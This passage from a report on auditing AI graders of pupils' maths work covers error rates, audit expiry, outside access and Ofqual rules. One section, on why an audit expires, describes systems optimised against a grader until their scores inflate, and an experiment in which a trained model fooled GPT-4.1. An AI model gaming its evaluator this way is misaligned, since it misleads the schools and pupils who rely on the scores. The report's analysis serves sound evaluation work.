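| Standard | Whose judgement should the grader match? | Two maths teachers wrote the rubric: right answer, with working that supports it |
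| Labelled sample | Do the error rates apply to all the work? | Random draw of 600 from 9,400 answers to September's test. One teacher labelled all 600 without seeing the verdicts; a second labelled 120 and agreed on 114; a third settled the other six |
| Errors by direction | Is the grader too lenient or too strict? | Passed 30 of 200 answers that should have failed (15%, 95% interval 11% to 21%); failed 12 of 400 that should have passed (3%, interval 2% to 5%) |
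| Errors by group | Who bears the mistakes? | Pupils learning English as an additional language: 6 of 40 wrongly passed, 4 of 80 wrongly failed. Other pupils: 24 of 160 and 8 of 320 |
| Unreadable replies | Did the software make up any verdicts? | 3 of 9,400; teachers marked these by hand |
| Earlier attempts | Could luck explain the result? | Five prompts, compared on June's answers only |
| Last audit | How old is the evidence? | 2 October 2026 |
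| Version | Which model gives the verdicts? | Snapshot `examplegrader-4-2`, in use since 19 October 2026 |
| Changes since the audit | Do the error rates still hold? | None to the prompt, the rubric or the parser |
| Next audit | When does this record expire? | March 2027, or sooner if the model changes |
| Challenges | What can a pupil do about a wrong verdict? | A teacher re-marks any answer on request |

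The error rates in the record belong to an earlier model, because the teachers finished the audit on 2 October and the group switched to the present snapshot on 19 October. The entry on changes is accurate but leaves out this switch, the most important change. By the record's own rule, the audit has expired. The head of maths should ask the group to run the 600 labelled answers through the new version, which would cost a few dollars and need no new labels.

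If the new version made the same errors, she could learn more from the counts than from the percentages alone. The grader passed 388 good answers and 30 bad ones, so about one pass in fourteen was wrong. A wrong pass could make a pupil miss the extra lessons. The rate of wrongful fails is twice as high for pupils learning English, but it is based on only four answers. Their true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, which is too wide a range to show whether the groups' rates differ.

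Some of the less obvious rows come from particular failures. Yang and colleagues, whose debate experiment had missing records, ask for the number of valid items, the number of readable replies and the rule for handling the rest. For a panel of graders, they also ask for the correlation between the graders' errors. Chehbouni and colleagues ask users to report which models and prompts they tried and why they stopped there.

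A longer record would also break the errors down by type of question. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on research reports overall, but 95.1% on criteria about format and 86.4% on criteria about reasoning. The overall figure would mislead a school that cares about reasoning. The record would also separate errors by language, because an audit of English answers is weak evidence about answers in Welsh. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found a tendency to trust graders too much and widespread reliance on one grader per study.

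*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey on how web pages get into AI-written answers, recommends keeping at least one measure that needs no grader. The schools could have teachers mark one short paper a year for this purpose.

### Why an audit expires

A change of model is the most obvious reason. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), gives another, which applies even if the grader never changes. The four-step argument concerns search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents.

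1. Researchers compare a grader with human assessors on the systems of the day, and the two agree.
2. Developers discover that the same kind of grader improves their systems when they build it in, for instance to reorder search results or filter training data. People who judge the results confirm that the improvement is real.
3. The systems under test now share the grader's preferences, so they differ from the systems on which researchers measured the agreement.
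4. Scores partly reflect how closely a system follows the grader, and a worse system can come out ahead.

If a developer builds the grader's model into a product, the product can improve while its score stops measuring quality. Suppose 60% of an AI tutor's draft answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, so the tutor scores 66%. The developer then uses the grader's model to reject drafts until one passes. Of every 100 drafts, 54 good ones and 12 bad ones pass, so 82% of the answers pupils see are now good. But if the model gives the same verdicts when it grades those answers, they all pass and the tutor scores 100%. A rival tutor without the filter scores 84% and ranks lower, even though 90% of its answers are good.

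The old error rates can't correct for this. Putting 100% into the sensitivity and specificity correction gives 117%, so the user can at least see that something is wrong. If the tutor and grader overlapped less, the corrected figure could look normal.

Dietz adds that a grader can distinguish systems only by qualities it can detect. As systems improve on those qualities, the grader loses the ability to tell good systems from the best ones.

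The paper is a short position paper with no new experiment. It cites studies for the gains in the second step and the unreliable scores in the fourth, but its claim that the whole field will move this way is a prediction. The experiment in which a trained Llama model fooled GPT-4.1, a grader it had never trained against, suggests that the overlap can arise without anyone building in the same grader. The argument probably also applies to schools if pupils start drafting essays with the model that marks them.

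Dietz thinks common safeguards, such as panels of graders, hidden labels and varied prompts, don't solve the problem, because developers can build each of them into their systems too. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the paper, points out that a developer can train a system against a whole panel. Dietz therefore relies on people in two ways.

Collecting new human judgements of the current systems in every evaluation cycle shows whether the grader still agrees with people. The judgements must be new because old labels may leak into the training data of later models.

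The other safeguard is an answer key that people write and a model can't guess from the question. In search research this is often a "nugget bank", a list of the facts that a good answer should contain. If the grader can infer the list, the evaluation only checks whether two models agree. The coat question is unsuitable because any current model will work out $75. A question about a class visit to a local mill could work if the key lists what the guide told the pupils. Dietz concedes that such keys are getting harder for people to write.

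Which parts of an audit need redoing depends on what has changed. When the model version changes, the new version has to regrade the old labelled answers. A new grading standard requires new labels, and new kinds of work require a new sample. If the work comes from systems that may contain the grader, only fresh labels on that work are sufficient, however recent the last audit was.

### What outsiders can test

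An outsider with API access and some labelled work can repeat much of an audit. Other questions need the provider's help.

| Question | What an API test can show | What the provider would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the grader err on this work? | Error rates, from a labelled sample | Nothing |
| Does length, order or style sway it? | The effect of changing one thing at a time | Nothing |
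| Has it changed? | Shifts in the scores, if someone kept earlier verdicts | A log of changes to the model, filters, defaults and serving software |
| Did its training data include the test? | Weak hints, such as whether it can continue a text | A search of the training data |
| What does it read besides the request? | Very little | The hidden instructions |
| Would the old version still give the old scores? | Nothing after retirement | Continued access to that version |

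*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access through queries and replies "black-box", access to a model's weights and internal activity "white-box", and access to source code, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box". Even black-box access should preferably include control of settings such as temperature, which some current models no longer allow. Access beyond queries is rare, and providers decide who gets it.

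More testing can sometimes make up for less access, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) offers a method for working out when. More testing works well for estimating a grader's error rate, because additional labels narrow the estimate without access to the weights. But no number of queries can bring back a retired model or prove that a test paper was absent from its training data.

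Providers have reason to be cautious, since the same paper notes that outsiders can extract training data or copy a model's abilities even through an API. But *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, observes that companies in other industries also have intellectual property to protect and still admit auditors. It cites a shared audit programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access.

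The provider of a closed grader could allow some outside checking without publishing anything. It could let an independent auditor read the hidden instructions and the change log under a confidentiality agreement, search its own training data for the test questions, and keep retired versions running for auditors alone. One school has no power to demand this, but an examination board or a large group of schools could make it a condition of the contract.

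The auditor should also be independent of the schools. If the group chooses which answers the auditor sees, it can leave out embarrassing ones, even by accident. The auditor should draw the sample from the full list of verdicts and find separate people to label it.

### Official guidance

England has the strictest rule. Ofqual (2024), the country's regulator of qualifications, told awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. The rules require human judgement in marking, and Ofqual was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It sees a place for AI in checking human marking. Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026, and its announcement, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, said the regulatory approach "remains the same". Gateway Qualifications'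 *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and that the ban also covers assessments that schools and colleges mark themselves for Gateway's qualifications. The invented grader therefore could not mark such a qualification alone, even with a faultless record.

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson considers what evidence might justify a larger role for AI. Williamson concludes that agreement with human marks is not enough, and that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. Each qualification needs its own evidence, and more of it as the stakes rise. The appendix reproduces 2025 guidelines from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, which call for a documented reason for using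 automated scoring, reviews of its performance during and after each test, and a process for handling errors.

City & Guilds, an awarding body, says in its guide for colleges that learners should know how the assessor and the AI system divide the marking, and how to raise a concern about an unfair result.

Other guidance, on graders that test AI models, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells independent evaluators to check a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. They should keep the grader's logs as well as those of the model under test, record the model version and the provider, and number each version of the evaluation. It also asks them to decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, because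 automation favours whatever a machine can easily score.

In January 2026, NIST, the US national standards institute, introduced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results, and NIST took comments on it until 31 March.

### Cost, privacy and exposed questions

Labelling takes the most time. At a minute per answer, the 720 labels in the sample record took 12 hours, or one hour for each of the twelve schools. At the 12 minutes per item that Peng and colleagues needed for their careful labels, 720 essays would take 144 hours. Schools can share an audit if they use the same model, prompt and rubric on similar pupils, and they can do less auditing where a wrong verdict does little harm. The International Network does not say which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize.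 A small random sample with fresh labels is the best candidate, because nobody can estimate the error rates without one.

Privacy is a stronger objection, since pupils have not agreed to have their essays published, but the record above contains none of their work. The group can publish counts and let an outside marker read the essays on school premises. Figures for very small subgroups of pupils need more care, because "one of two pupils wrongly failed" may identify someone. The group can merge these figures in the public version and give the auditor the full ones. It should say that it has merged them, or readers may assume that nobody checked the small subgroups.

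Publishing test questions and answer keys would let next year's pupils learn them, and AI developers might train on them. The schools can release old questions and keep current ones sealed. If they publish a hash of the sealed file today, they can show later that nobody altered it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. When the schools retire the questions, they release the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The file should include the labels as well as the questions, so that nobody can change a label unnoticed. The grader's provider still receives the questions with every answer it grades, so the schools also need a contract that forbids it to train on them.
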